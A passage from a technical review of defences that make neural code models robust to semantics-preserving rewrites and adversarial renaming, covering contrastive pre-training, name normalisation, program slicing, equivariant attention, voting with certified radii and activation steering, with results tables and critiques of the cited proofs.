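A direct rewrite would put `i++` at the end of the `while` body, where `continue` would skip it and the loop would get stuck at the first negative number. If `init` declares a variable, the operator also adds a surrounding block to keep the variable out of scope in later code. Java and C/C++ use all six operators. Python uses only renaming, the expansion of `+=` and the reversal of `if`.

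Each training rewrite applies one operator. He and colleagues mix pairs of original and rewritten code with easier self-contrast pairs, in which both snippets are the same code with different tokens masked. The total loss averages the masked-token losses on the original and its partner, then adds the supervised contrastive loss with equal weight. The training data are the Java and Python functions in CodeSearchNet, a public collection. Training each encoder takes about 80 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors.

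They applied InvPT to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and the two ContraBERT models built from them. Each has about 125 million parameters, and such small encoders remain in use for cheap, high-volume work such as removing duplicates from training data. After further training on unmodified programs for each task, the encoders took two tests:

- In clone detection, the encoder ranks programs by how similar their embeddings are to that of a given program. The score, out of 100, is highest when the other solutions to the same programming problem come first.
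- In classification, a model with an added output layer predicts which problem a program solves, and the score is plain accuracy.

Both tests used four sets of solutions to programming exercises: Java250, Python800, C++1400 and POJ104, which contains C and C++. For the robustness test, He and colleagues rewrote each test program by applying all the operators available for its language in sequence. The table shows the results for GraphCodeBERT. The last column gives the gain on rewritten code as a share of the original drop.

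| Task | Test set | Original code, before InvPT | Rewritten code, before | Rewritten code, after | Drop recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | Java250 | 82.2 | 53.5 | 62.3 | 31 |
| Clone detection | Python800 | 86.1 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 40 |
| Clone detection | C++1400 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 33.7 | 12 |
| Clone detection | POJ104 | 84.1 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 34 |
| Classification | Java250 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 71.3 | 12 |
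| Classification | Python800 | 99.1 | 78.5 | 84.6 | 30 |
| Classification | C++1400 | 89.7 | 41.5 | 44.2 | 6 |
| Classification | POJ104 | 98.7 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 1 |

InvPT raised the score on rewritten programs for every encoder and test set. The median gain was 8.1 points for clone detection and 3.6 for classification. The largest gain was 19.2 points, for CodeBERT on Python classification, which He and colleagues treat as an outlier; the next largest was 10.7. Scores on original code mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

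InvPT leaves most of the drop in performance on rewritten code, recovering a median of 29.6% of it in clone detection and 8.7% in classification. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because part of the gain on rewritten code comes from a better encoder overall. With InvPT, GraphCodeBERT's clone-detection score on POJ104 also rose by 6.6 points on original code, so the gap between original and rewritten programs shrank only from 25.5 points to 23.3. A larger encoder doesn't solve the problem by itself either. CodeSage, with 1.3 billion parameters and no InvPT, fell from 72.4 to 25.9 on the Java clone test.

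He and colleagues kept C and C++ out of the InvPT training to see whether invariance learned on other languages would transfer. It transferred in part. On C++1400, clone detection on rewritten code improved by 3.4 to 5.8 points, compared with 8.1 to 11.0 on Java250. The operators change features that the languages share, such as loops, branches and names, and many keywords and symbols are the same. The encoders' training for the task did include ordinary C++ programs. He and colleagues write that CodeBERT's initial training also included C/C++, but Liu and colleagues list six languages for that training, and neither C nor C++ is among them. If that list is right, the transfer is more impressive.

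### Which part of the training helps

In ablations that removed one component at a time, He and colleagues found that InvPT kept just over half of its gain on rewritten code without the contrastive loss. Across the four clone-detection sets, full InvPT raised CodeBERT's score on rewritten code by an average of 7.1 points, and training on the same original and rewritten programs with only masked-token prediction raised it by 3.9 points. These figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the contrastive loss is the main source of the gains. Some of the 3.9 points may come from extra training alone, since there was no comparison model that continued training on unmodified code.

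The other components made less difference. Removing self-contrast pairs lowered scores on rewritten code by up to 1.4 points but raised the POJ104 score by 0.4. Adding English descriptions to training raised scores on rewritten code by 0.8 points on average and lowered those on original code by 0.2. Every figure comes from a single training run, and He et al. advise caution about differences of a point or less.

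They did not compare the supervised contrastive loss with InfoNCE, so its benefit in practice is unknown. They say that batches often contain several rewrites of one function. But according to Jia and colleagues, the Java and Python parts of CodeSearchNet contain roughly 1.1 million functions. A batch of 256 pairs contains 32,640 ways to choose two, so only about 3% of random batches would include the same function twice. The loss can make much difference only if the batches are not random or the same functions recur often in the data.

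A simpler alternative, which He and colleagues did not test, is to skip the pre-training and add rewritten programs to the training data for each task. InvPT has the advantage that one round of training can serve many tasks, but we don't know whether it also makes models more robust on any single task than the simpler method would.

### Rewrites outside the training family

The InvPT test combines operators that the training used one at a time. It includes no new operators, so He and colleagues claim invariance only to this family of rewrites. ContraBERT's result without renaming shows how much the choice of operators can matter.

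Even a different version of the same rewrite may cause new errors. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 clone detectors with 51 code-rewriting operators. A tool that converts an `if` into a `switch` can let several cases share one block of code or give each case its own copy. They compared such alternatives at the same places in the code and with the same number of edits. The alternatives often caused similar total losses, but the detectors failed on different pairs of programs. Combining all the operators lowered the F1 score by at least 10 points in 21 of the 25 combinations of detector and dataset that started above 90.

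Newer embedding models are also more stable under some rewrites than others. *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) measured how far rewriting code moved its embeddings in 14 models. Changes to control flow, such as using a different kind of loop, moved the embeddings least in every model. Splitting code into functions and adding code with no effect moved them much more. In models that were good at finding programs that do the same thing, embeddings moved less than in the other models under every kind of rewrite. For changes to functions, the average shift was 5.5 in these models and 11.5 in the others. *CLARC* (2026), a code-search benchmark, found that embeddings moved further when renamed identifiers made up more of the text.

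None of InvPT's six operators splits or merges functions, yet moving repeated statements into a helper function is one of the natural edits that Zhu and colleagues found so harmful to security agents. An encoder trained on these operators may therefore gain little protection against the edits programmers make when they reorganise code.

### Rewrites that change what a program does

Contrastive training assumes that a rewrite is equivalent to the original. If it is not, the loss teaches the encoder to ignore a real difference. InvPT's expansion of `+=` can make this mistake in Python:

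```python
def add(log, item):
    log += [item]
```

If `log` is a list, this function adds an item to the caller's list. After the rewrite to `log = log + [item]`, Python builds a new list inside the function and leaves the caller's list unchanged. The C/C++ version of this rewrite first checks that the variable is a basic number. The Python version rewrites every `+=`, because Python source code usually doesn't give the variable's type. He and colleagues expect few of their programs to be affected, since programming exercises mostly add numbers, but they did not count how many are.

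Basic numeric types can also cause problems. In Java, if `x` is a `byte`, `x += 1` compiles but `x = x + 1` does not, because the sum is an `int` and converting it to a `byte` requires an explicit cast.

One of the operators used to train ContraBERT deletes a random line, so the resulting program is generally not equivalent to the original. Liu and colleagues included it to prevent overfitting. If the deleted line checks the size of a buffer, the loss trains the model to give a safe function and a vulnerable one similar representations. Their results show no harm from this. ContraBERT detected defects slightly better than CodeBERT (64.2% against 62.1%), and it was slightly more robust to renaming when trained with the operator than without it. However, these averages could hide errors on functions where a single line determines whether the code is vulnerable.

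Errors of this kind are common in published tools. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 transformations in 28 publications that were supposed to preserve a program's behaviour. They implemented 39 of them using code shared by four publications, applied them to C functions and checked up to 20 results for each by hand. They found changes in behaviour for 23 of the 39. They also report difficulty reusing the shared code, so some of the errors may not have affected the original experiments.

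More recent checks are more reassuring. Zhu and colleagues examined 63 transformations in three projects and found 58 fully equivalent. The other five changed what happens when a value is missing. In the compression library c-blosc2, for instance, the original program crashed when the compressor name was missing, whereas the rewritten code chose a default compressor. They accepted the change because the inputs in their experiment could not trigger it. But the rewrite removed a real bug, which would matter for a model meant to find crashes in general.

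Unsound rewrites also distort robustness tests. If a rewrite changes what a program does, a model may be right to change its answer, but the test counts this as a failure.

### Whether similar embeddings give stable predictions

Even with sound rewrites, contrastive training only makes embeddings similar, and a classifier can still draw its boundary between two similar embeddings. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out how similar they must be for a linear classifier. Such a classifier gives label $k$ the score $w_k \cdot g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the embedding and $w_k$ a vector of weights. If a rewrite turns $x$ into $x'$, the lead of the predicted label $y$ over another label $j$ changes by

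$$(w_y - w_j) \cdot (g(x') - g(x))$$

This change is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The prediction therefore stays the same if, for every other label $j$:

$$\lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert < \frac{w_y \cdot g(x) - w_j \cdot g(x)}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the original embedding to the boundary with label $j$. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are still $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.98} = 0.2$ apart. If the original embedding lies 0.1 from the boundary, the rewritten program's embedding can fall on the other side.

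Contrastive training cannot rule this out, because it takes place before the classifier exists. Its loss also depends on relative similarity, so once a rewrite is much closer to its original than unrelated programs are, moving it closer still barely lowers the loss. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified network, that an encoder can minimise the ordinary contrastive loss and still produce a classifier that is easy to attack. Adversarial pre-training can avoid this, which supports CLAWSAT's choice of difficult rewrites.

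Fine-tuning can erase the similarity because it usually changes the encoder as well as the classifier. Nern and colleagues adapted an adversarially trained image network to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With the encoder held fixed, clean accuracy was 70.9% and robust accuracy was 42.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network raised clean accuracy to 94.2% but lowered robust accuracy to 3.9%. The effect depends on the starting network, however. With a network trained on a different image collection, full fine-tuning raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 15.8% to 38.4%.

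The evidence from code points to the first pattern. Jia and colleagues found that, with the encoder fixed, adversarial rewrites in pre-training raised the F1 score under attack from 15.5 to 19.1 for Python summaries. After full fine-tuning, the advantage over random rewrites was 1.0 point, and after ordinary adversarial training it was 0.3. Fine-tuning made both scores much higher, so the summariser became more robust, but the choice of pre-training then made little difference.

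This may also help explain why InvPT recovered less in classification than in clone detection. Contrastive training improves the similarity of embeddings, which clone detection uses directly, while classification adds an output layer trained only on unmodified programs. This explanation remains a guess because He and colleagues did not measure how far their embeddings moved compared with the distance to the boundary.

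A detector that converts a similarity score to yes or no at a fixed threshold can also give unstable answers. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting programs sometimes shifted the scores but left true clones ranked above other pairs, so a new threshold could recover some of the lost accuracy. In other cases the scores of clones and non-clones overlapped more than before, and no threshold could separate them as well as it had before the rewriting. A prediction is guaranteed to stay the same under every classifier and threshold only if the embedding does not change at all, which requires an exactly invariant model.

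## Methods that guarantee an unchanged prediction

Adversarial and contrastive training teach a model to tolerate most rewrites, but the model can still fail on any particular program. A guarantee removes that possibility for a stated set of changes $T$. The prediction must be the same before and after every change in the set:

$$f(t(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every program } x \text{ and every change } t \in T$$

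A guarantee that the prediction will not change has to follow from how the model computes its answer, as it does for the disconnected nodes of a pruned graph. Testing cannot establish it. The guarantee covers only changes in $T$, and an unchanged prediction can still be wrong.

### Erasing names

The simplest way to guarantee an unchanged prediction is to convert all variants of a program to one standard version, called a canonical form, before giving it to the model. If a function $c$ does the conversion, then $c(t(x)) = c(x)$ and therefore $f(c(t(x))) = f(c(x))$. The model receives the same input both times, so the guarantee holds regardless of how the model was trained.

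For renaming, a tool can replace each name with a numbered placeholder in order of first appearance. Take this function:

```c
int area(int width, int height)
{
    return width * height;
}
```

Its canonical form is:

```c
int FUNC0(int VAR0, int VAR1)
{
    return VAR0 * VAR1;
}
```

Every consistent renaming of `area` gives the same result. The numbering must not depend on the names. If the tool numbered variables alphabetically, `height` would be `VAR0` and `width` would be `VAR1`, but renaming `width` to `a` would swap the numbers and change the model's input. The tool also has to remove comments, which may mention the old names.

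Numbered placeholders keep more information than the single "unknown" symbol that Yefet and colleagues used, because the numbering preserves which occurrences belong to the same variable. With one symbol for all variables, `a - b` and `b - a` become identical.

Replacing names with placeholders still removes what they reveal about the program's purpose. A function that multiplies `price` by `quantity` has the same canonical form as `area`, so a model that suggests function names can't tell them apart. This doesn't affect a vulnerability detector, since both functions do the same thing, but it can lose important information when a function calls another whose body is in a different file. If the tool also erases the names of called functions, `check_length(n)` and `log_length(n)` both become `FUNC1(VAR0)`, and the model's input no longer shows whether the program checks the length before copying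 data. Keeping the names of called functions preserves this information but lets an attacker who can rename those functions influence the prediction.

### Normalisation compared with adversarial fine-tuning

Gonçalves (2025), in *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested name erasure and adversarial fine-tuning on the same detector. The detector was LLaMA 3.2, a 1.23-billion-parameter language model already fine-tuned to label C and C++ functions with erased names as vulnerable or not. The dataset contained 10,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, with a tenth set aside for testing.

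A tool called SCoPE2 produced the adversarial versions. It renamed the functions and half of the variables, inserted dead code, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, reversed comparisons and replaced constants such as `true` with expressions such as `1 == 1`. Gonçalves fine-tuned the detector on rewritten functions, then added a step that erased all names before each prediction.

| Detector | Test code | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
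|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unmodified apart from erased names | 66 | 66 |
| Original | Rewritten | 60 | 59 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | Rewritten | 65 | 65 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | Rewritten, then names erased | 64 | 63 |

Fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the loss, and adding name erasure lowered F1 by two points. With about 1,000 test functions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the last two rows may not really differ. The final round of fine-tuning also used code that kept half of its variable names, which left the detector slightly less adapted to fully erased names and could explain a small loss.

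The test also understates the benefit of erasing names, because SCoPE2 applied fixed rewrites and did not search for harmful names. A search such as ALERT could lower the fine-tuned detector's accuracy below 65%. No choice of variable names can change the predictions in the last row, but dead code and altered loops still can, and Gonçalves suggests that the detector may have become more sensitive to them.

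SCoPE2 replaced function and variable names and removed comments in 1,000 functions in only six seconds on four processor cores. But the model needs to be trained on code in the same form, because Gonçalves warns that normalising the input of a model trained on ordinary code can lower its performance considerably. *UNICODE* (2025) also normalises identifiers to defend against renaming, on the grounds that possible renamings are virtually infinite and a defender can't know the attacker's pattern in advance.

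### Normalising structure as well as names

Normalising a program's structure is older than neural code models. Wang, Su and Ma (2008), in *Program normalization for removing code variations*, transformed a graph of the dependencies between a program's statements so that different ways of writing the same thing produced the same graph. They wanted to make ordinary program analysis easier and to test whether two pieces of source code were equivalent.

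In *CoDefense*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2026) defend pre-trained code models by normalising code at several levels of granularity, both in the training data and in each new input. They tested the tool on 27 combinations of three models, three tasks and three attacks. On average, it stopped 95.33% of the attacks, and it improved time efficiency by 85.86% compared with adversarial training.

Two of the three attacks, WIR-Random and ALERT, only rename variables. The third, StyleTransfer, inserts dead code and restructures the program. This is a reasonable sample of the field. Tian and colleagues list 14 published attacks, of which 13 rename variables and four of those do nothing else. They left out attacks that insert calls to malicious or non-existent library functions, because they assume that scanners or tests would catch any edit that changes what a program does.

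A complete canonical form would have prevented the attacks from changing any prediction. The remaining 4.67% must therefore come from variants that the tool did not make identical, or from programs that the model got wrong even in their normalised form. The overall figure does not separate these causes, and only the first means that the guarantee failed.

Some gaps are unavoidable. A tool that gave all equivalent programs the same form could decide whether any two programs do the same thing, simply by comparing their forms, and no algorithm can decide that in general. Dead code illustrates the problem:

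```c
if (n * (n + 1) % 2 != 0) { log_error(n); }
```

One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the condition is never true. A tool that only removes blocks starting with `if (false)` would leave this line in place. A new rule could catch this condition, but an attacker could then use a different arithmetic fact. In practice, the guarantee covers only a finite list of rewrites that the tool can undo.

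### Cutting a program down to a slice

Another way to make variants identical is to delete the parts in which they differ. A program slice contains only the statements that can affect a chosen operation. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, use slices to detect memory errors in C and C++ code. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the code and writes a search query for Joern, a tool that stores a program's syntax, control flow and dependencies in one graph.
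2. Joern runs the query to find a path from a risky value to an operation where it could do harm.
3. Joern adds the variables that appear on the same lines as the path, and every statement that influences the path or those variables.
4. A second language model reads the resulting slice and labels it vulnerable or safe.

In one example, a buffer overflow in a Linux network driver, the path runs from the variable `len` to the `skb_put` call, which fails if `len` is too large. The slice reduces the function from 85 lines to 18. Across four datasets, slicing removed 67.84% to 90.93% of the code.

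An edit that leaves the slice unchanged cannot change the label, but only edits to comments are certain to do this, because comments never appear in a slice. Renaming a variable far from the vulnerability could affect the slice, because the model that writes the query reads the original code and could write a different query. Bielik and Vechev avoided this problem by using a local rule to choose edges. Adding dead code can also change the slice. For example, if the added code is `if (1 == 2) { len = 0; }`, an analysis that does not evaluate the condition will include the assignment because it appears to affect `len`.

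A different query can easily change the answer. Three security experts examined 50 of the queries. When the final label was wrong, 40% of the queries had targeted the wrong type of vulnerability and another 32% had missed necessary context. The queries matched the actual vulnerability in 76% of the cases where the label was right.

Lekssays and colleagues tested the system's robustness on three datasets with roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe examples, so guessing would score about 50%. The table shows percentage accuracy.

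| Edit | FormAI | PrimeVul | SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or comments removed | 81.5 | 72.5 | 60.2 |
| Parameters renamed | 81.5 | 73.8 | 55.5 |
| Dead code inserted | 80.7 | 66.5 | 62.2 |
| Function body moved to a new function | 83.6 | 67.5 | 62.2 |

They edited the slices after Joern had produced them, so the inserted dead code went straight to the second model. The table therefore measures that model's learned tolerance, which varies. It does not show how much dead code the slicing would have removed or how often an edit would have changed the query. PrimeVul has only 80 test functions, so its largest drop amounts to about five of them. On SVEN, which the system had not seen in training, renaming parameters lowered the share of vulnerabilities it found from 95.3% to 69.8%. The slices keep the original names, so also erasing the names would have prevented this loss.

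### Groups, equivariance and invariance

Instead of rewriting the input, Pei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, changed the network so that reordering independent statements cannot affect its prediction. Their simplest example has two statements:

```c
x = 2;
y = 4;
```

Neither statement uses the other's result, so swapping them doesn't change what the program does. The two possible transformations, swapping and doing nothing, form a group. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, an inverse for each transformation, and the result of applying any two in a row. The swap is its own inverse, because swapping twice restores the original order.

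The network, called SymC, handles the swap in two stages. Its layers are equivariant, so if the original program gives the vectors $(e_x, e_y)$, the swapped one gives $(e_y, e_x)$. The final step takes the average, $(e_x + e_y)/2$, which is the same in either order and therefore invariant. With $r$ for the layers, $p$ for the final step and $g$ for the swap:

$$p(r(g \cdot x)) = p(g \cdot r(x)) = p(r(x))$$

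An ordinary transformer does not have this property, because it adds each token's position in the text to its embedding, and the swap changes those positions. Without positions, self-attention (the step in which tokens exchange information) is equivariant to every reordering. That is too much, because some reorderings change what the program does:

```c
a = a + 1;
b = a;
```

If these two statements swap places, `b` gets the old value of `a`, so the network has to distinguish the two orders. It also has to ignore the order of `x = 2` and `y = 4`.

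### How SymC's attention respects valid swaps

SymC gets information about statement order from the program dependence graph, which has an edge from one statement to another if the second must come later. In the last example, there is an edge from `a = a + 1` to `b = a`, but none between `x = 2` and `y = 4`. Token positions restart from 1 in each statement, so they don't encode the order of statements.

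The graph enters the calculation as a matrix $d$ with one number for each pair of tokens. Half of the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) use the longest path from the nearest common ancestor of the two statements to the first statement, and the other half use the longest path to the second. Let $e$ be the matrix of token vectors, with one column per token, let $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ be learned weights, and let $s$ be the softmax function, which converts each column of scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, each head computes:

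$$A(e, d) = W_v e \cdot s\left((W_k e)^{\top} W_q e + d\right)$$

A reordering of the statements corresponds to a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column. It changes $e$ to $eP$. If the reordering keeps all the dependencies, the graph of the new program is the old one with its nodes in a different order, so $d$ becomes $P^{\top} d P$. Putting both into the formula gives:

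$$W_v e P \cdot s\left(P^{\top}\left((W_k e)^{\top} W_q e + d\right)P\right) = W_v e P P^{\top} s\left((W_k e)^{\top} W_q e + d\right) P = A(e, d)\,P$$

The first step works because softmax treats all positions alike, and the second because $P P^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. The output is the original output in the new order, as equivariance requires. Pei and colleagues prove this for the case where $d$ stays the same ($P^{\top} d P = d$), for example when both statements have exactly the same connections. The calculation above also covers a program where a later line uses `x` but not `y`, because SymC recomputes $d$ for each program.

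Swapping `a = a + 1` and `b = a` reverses the dependency between them. The new matrix is no longer a reordered copy of the old one, so the network may give a different answer.

### What SymC's guarantee covers

The guarantee depends on the analysis that builds the graph. For safety, the analysis treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so the graph includes some unnecessary edges. For Java, it also adds edges that keep statements within their own block of straight-line code. Swapping two independent statements may therefore change the prediction if the graph connects them. Missing a real dependency would be worse, because SymC might then be unable to distinguish two programs that behave differently.

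SymC's guarantee does not cover adding or deleting dead code. These edits do not form a group, because deletion has no inverse when the shortened program does not show what was removed. Pei and colleagues suggest using a more general structure, the semigroup, for such cases. Renaming fits the theory as a permutation of the vocabulary, but SymC's guarantee covers only the reordering of statements. A network invariant to every permutation of names would have to treat all names alike, which would lose the same information as erasing them.

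The main experiment on source code was predicting Java method names. Pei and colleagues trained SymC on ten projects without pre-training and tested it on an eleventh. The table compares it with several other models of the time. The last column shows how many predictions changed when independent statements swapped places.

| Model | F1, original order | F1, reordered | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
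| SymC (68 million parameters) | 36.3 | 36.3 | 0 |
| WizardCoder (3 billion) | 33.9 | 34.6 | 14 |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 31.7 | 31.4 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 43 |
| GraphCodeBERT (481 million) | 20.8 | 20.6 | 31 |

Across the nine models compared with SymC, 31.4% of predictions changed on average. Their F1 scores hardly changed, because about as many predictions improved as got worse. The benefit of the guarantee on this task is therefore stable individual answers, not higher average accuracy after reordering. On defect prediction, reordering changed only 1.3% to 13.5% of the other models' answers. SymC had an F1 score of 68.8 on that task, and the next best model, UniXcoder, had 67.1.

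The symmetry may also help a network learn from limited data. On the task of predicting which region of memory an instruction uses, SymC's F1 score was 36.4% higher than that of the same network with ordinary relative positions, and 14.5% higher than that of a version that ignored the order of statements completely.

Pei and colleagues also tested SymC on edits its guarantee doesn't cover, including renamed variables, unused statements and different types of loop. It outperformed GPT-4 by 16.1% and WizardCoder by 1.63%, but Code Llama outperformed it by 10%. They attribute this to Code Llama's much larger training set of code and text, which helps it choose words for a method name. They expect a little fine-tuning to be enough to adapt an existing model to the new attention layers, but all of SymC's main results come from networks trained from scratch.

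### Voting over renamed copies

EnBecome, a defence by Han and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It gives the model many randomly altered copies of a program and takes the most common answer. Because it changes only the inputs and how the outputs are combined, it does not refine the model's representation, but it is a useful standard for judging methods that do.

Their example is a C function with a memory error. CodeBERT detects the error until an attacker renames the parameters `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`. EnBecome handles such a function as follows:

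1. It randomly selects 90% of the identifiers.
2. It inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in each selected name and makes the same change everywhere the name occurs. For example, `env` can become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`.
3. It repeats this to produce 100 copies and runs the model on each one.
4. It returns the label that the model gave most often.

This works because an attacker has to find names that happen to mislead the model, and small changes to those names usually restore the correct answer.

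Han and colleagues compared EnBecome with two defences that require training. SPACE trains the model against worst-case shifts in the embeddings of names, and RoPGen trains it on programs rewritten in different coding styles. All figures in the table are for CodeBERT on defect detection. The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by (1 − the average success rate of the three attacks).

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | MHM success (%) | ALERT success (%) | CODA success (%) | Implied robust accuracy (%) |
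|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86 | 36.12 | 46.80 | 44.39 | 35.6 |
| SPACE | 64.23 | 23.40 | 29.85 | 28.64 | 46.7 |
| RoPGen | 63.40 | 20.50 | 21.47 | 23.34 | 49.6 |
| EnBecome | 62.15 | 8.80 | 8.74 | 11.70 | 56.1 |

EnBecome lowered the average attack success rate from 42.43% to 9.74%, compared with 27.29% for SPACE. The paper's abstract reports a 0.29-point drop in accuracy, but the detailed results show a rise of 0.29 points, from 61.86% to 62.15%. In other tests, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.31% to 63.10% for GraphCodeBERT and from 48.16% to 45.75% for Code Llama. Code Llama was already less accurate than random guessing on this two-label task, so the fall in ALERT's success rate against it, from 68.74% to 28.65%, has little practical value.

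SPACE had the highest clean accuracy of the four. It could be combined with voting because EnBecome works with any model, but Han and colleagues did not report results for the combination.

### How the certified radius works

EnBecome also reports each program's certified radius, which is the number of identifiers an attacker could supposedly rename without changing the vote. The argument is about how often the renamed identifiers remain visible to the model.

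Suppose a program has $h$ identifiers, each copy leaves $k$ of them as they were, and an attacker renames $r$. If none of the renamed identifiers is among the $k$ that a copy leaves alone, the attack should have no effect on that copy. The probability that at least one of them is among the $k$ is

$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

With ten identifiers, of which each copy leaves one alone, $\beta$ is 0.1 if the attacker renames one identifier and 0.4 if the attacker renames four. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the correct label on a random copy. Han and colleagues argue that the attack can lower $p$ by at most $\beta p$. The correct label keeps its majority if

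$$\underline{p} - \beta \, \overline{p} > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ are lower and upper estimates of $p$ from the 100 votes. If all 100 votes are correct, the lower estimate is 0.933 and the upper one is almost 1. For four renamed identifiers, the left side is about 0.933 − 0.4 = 0.533, which is enough. For five it is 0.433, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most four of the ten names. The statistical confidence is 99.9%, so the certificate is slightly weaker than the exact guarantee that comes from erasing names.

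For defect detection, the average certified radius was 1.63 identifiers, and functions had 6.55 identifiers on average. For clone detection, the averages were 2.39 and 8.20. Since a radius is a whole number, an average of 1.63 means that some functions have a radius of 1 or 0. For most functions, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can rename every variable.

### Whether the proof covers an arbitrary new name

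The more serious of the proof's two gaps concerns copies in which EnBecome edits all of the renamed identifiers. The proof assumes that such a copy looks the same whether it comes from the original program or the attacked one. This would be true if EnBecome replaced the selected names with a fixed placeholder, as the proof's term "masked" suggests, but it only edits a few of their characters. A copy of the original function might contain `nbiQts` where a copy of the attacked one contains `mQp3`. The model can then give different answers for the two copies, so the proof does not establish the certified radius for an arbitrary new name.

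Han and colleagues point out that a sequence of insertions, replacements and deletions can turn any name into any other. This does not complete the proof, which requires the two sets of copies to have the same probabilities. A few random edits to `CPUArchState` will almost never produce a name that a few edits to `inverse` would also produce.

The other gap is easier to repair. The proof multiplies $p$ by $\beta$, which assumes that the model's answer is independent of which names a copy leaves alone. But the model could be right mainly in the copies that the attack affects, and the correct answer's share of the vote could then fall by up to $\beta$ instead of $\beta p$. If $p$ is exactly 0.9 and the attacker renames four of ten identifiers, the published condition gives 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54 and certifies the prediction. Subtracting $\beta$ instead gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is not a majority.

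Replacing the selected names with placeholders and using the safe calculation would make the certificate valid for any new names, up to the sampling error. These changes might also affect the accuracy and the radius, so the published figures could not be relied on for the modified method. Replacing all of the names instead of 90% would be the same as erasing names, because every copy would be identical and one call to the model would be enough.

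Neither gap affects the attack success rates, which were measured for the attacks tried. The certificate would not cover structural edits even if the proof were correct, because the radius counts only identifiers.

### The cost in model calls

EnBecome needs no training but calls the model 100 times for every prediction. On defect detection, it took 0.724 seconds per function, compared with 0.015 seconds for a model trained with SPACE. Using 1,000 copies brought no further gain, and the average attack success rate was 10.10%.

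Han and colleagues also list a preparation time of 1,328 seconds for EnBecome, 2,240 for SPACE and 141,010 (about 39 hours) for RoPGen. SPACE and RoPGen are training methods, so they need this time only once. EnBecome spends it generating altered copies of the 1,000 test functions, so every new function adds about 1.3 seconds. Including this, EnBecome takes about two seconds longer per function than SPACE, and after about 1,100 functions the extra time exceeds SPACE's training time.

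## Correcting attention and hidden states in large code models

Adversarial and contrastive training adjust every weight in a network. This is practical for a small encoder such as CodeBERT, but much harder for a large language model with billions of weights. Voting needs no training but takes far more computation for every answer. Researchers have therefore looked for small corrections to already trained models.

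Retraining can also damage a model's other abilities. *Activation Steering for Robust Type Prediction in CodeLLMs* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B, an open code model with about a billion weights, on programs where renamed types had made it predict the wrong type. After one pass over the data, the fine-tuned model did as well on new programs of this kind as the original model did with the paper's own, much smaller correction, but it had become much worse at completing code. Mixing ordinary code into the training data might have limited the damage.

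Each layer of a large language model applies attention and then a small two-layer network, the MLP. A correction can take one of three forms:

- Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a hidden state while the model runs.
- Model editing permanently changes a few weights, such as one matrix in one layer.
- Attention steering changes how much the model draws on each earlier token while it runs.

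All three require access to the model's internals, so a programmer who uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply them.

### Activation steering for type prediction

Python and TypeScript let programmers annotate some variables with types and leave the rest without. Lucchetti and Guha asked models to fill in a missing annotation, such as `float` in this function:

```python
def delta_x(p: Point, x: float):
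    p.x = p.x + x
```

They then edited the rest of the program without changing its behaviour or the right answer. They could rename the parameter `x` to `tmp`, rename the class `Point` to `Type0`, delete the annotation `Point`, or give a built-in type a new name. In one 70-line Python program, renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` made StarCoderBase-1B predict `Repository`, a type that does not exist, instead of `dict`.

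The method turns such failures into a correction:

1. Collect real programs for which the model predicts the right type.
2. Apply random edits of a chosen kind, one after another, until the model makes a mistake. The original $p^+$ and the edited program $p^-$ form a pair.
3. Run the model on both programs and save the hidden state of the last token before the answer, at every layer.
4. Average the differences between the two hidden states over all the pairs.
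5. For a new program, add this average to the hidden state of the last token before the answer.

With $A_\ell(p)$ for the saved hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $D$ for the set of pairs, the steering vector is:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p^+, p^-) \in D} \left(A_\ell(p^+) - A_\ell(p^-)\right)$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. If the hidden state is (3, 1) for an original program and (1, 0) for its edited version, the difference is (2, 1). If a second pair has a difference of (0, 3), the average difference is (1, 2), which the method adds to the hidden state for every new program. Averaging over hundreds of pairs cancels much of what is specific to one program and keeps what the failures have in common. Steering works best at five neighbouring layers in the middle or somewhat later part of the network, with a separate vector for each layer.

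The same vector is applied to every program, so it cannot contain the answer for any particular one. It could still push the model towards a common type such as `str`. To prevent this, Lucchetti and Guha allowed each type at most 25 times in a dataset. They conclude that the model can still work out the type after the edit but does not use this ability, and that the vector reactivates it. For some of the corrections, the vector may instead help a model recall a type it has already seen, since the original files were in the training data of most of the models.

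### How many type errors steering corrects

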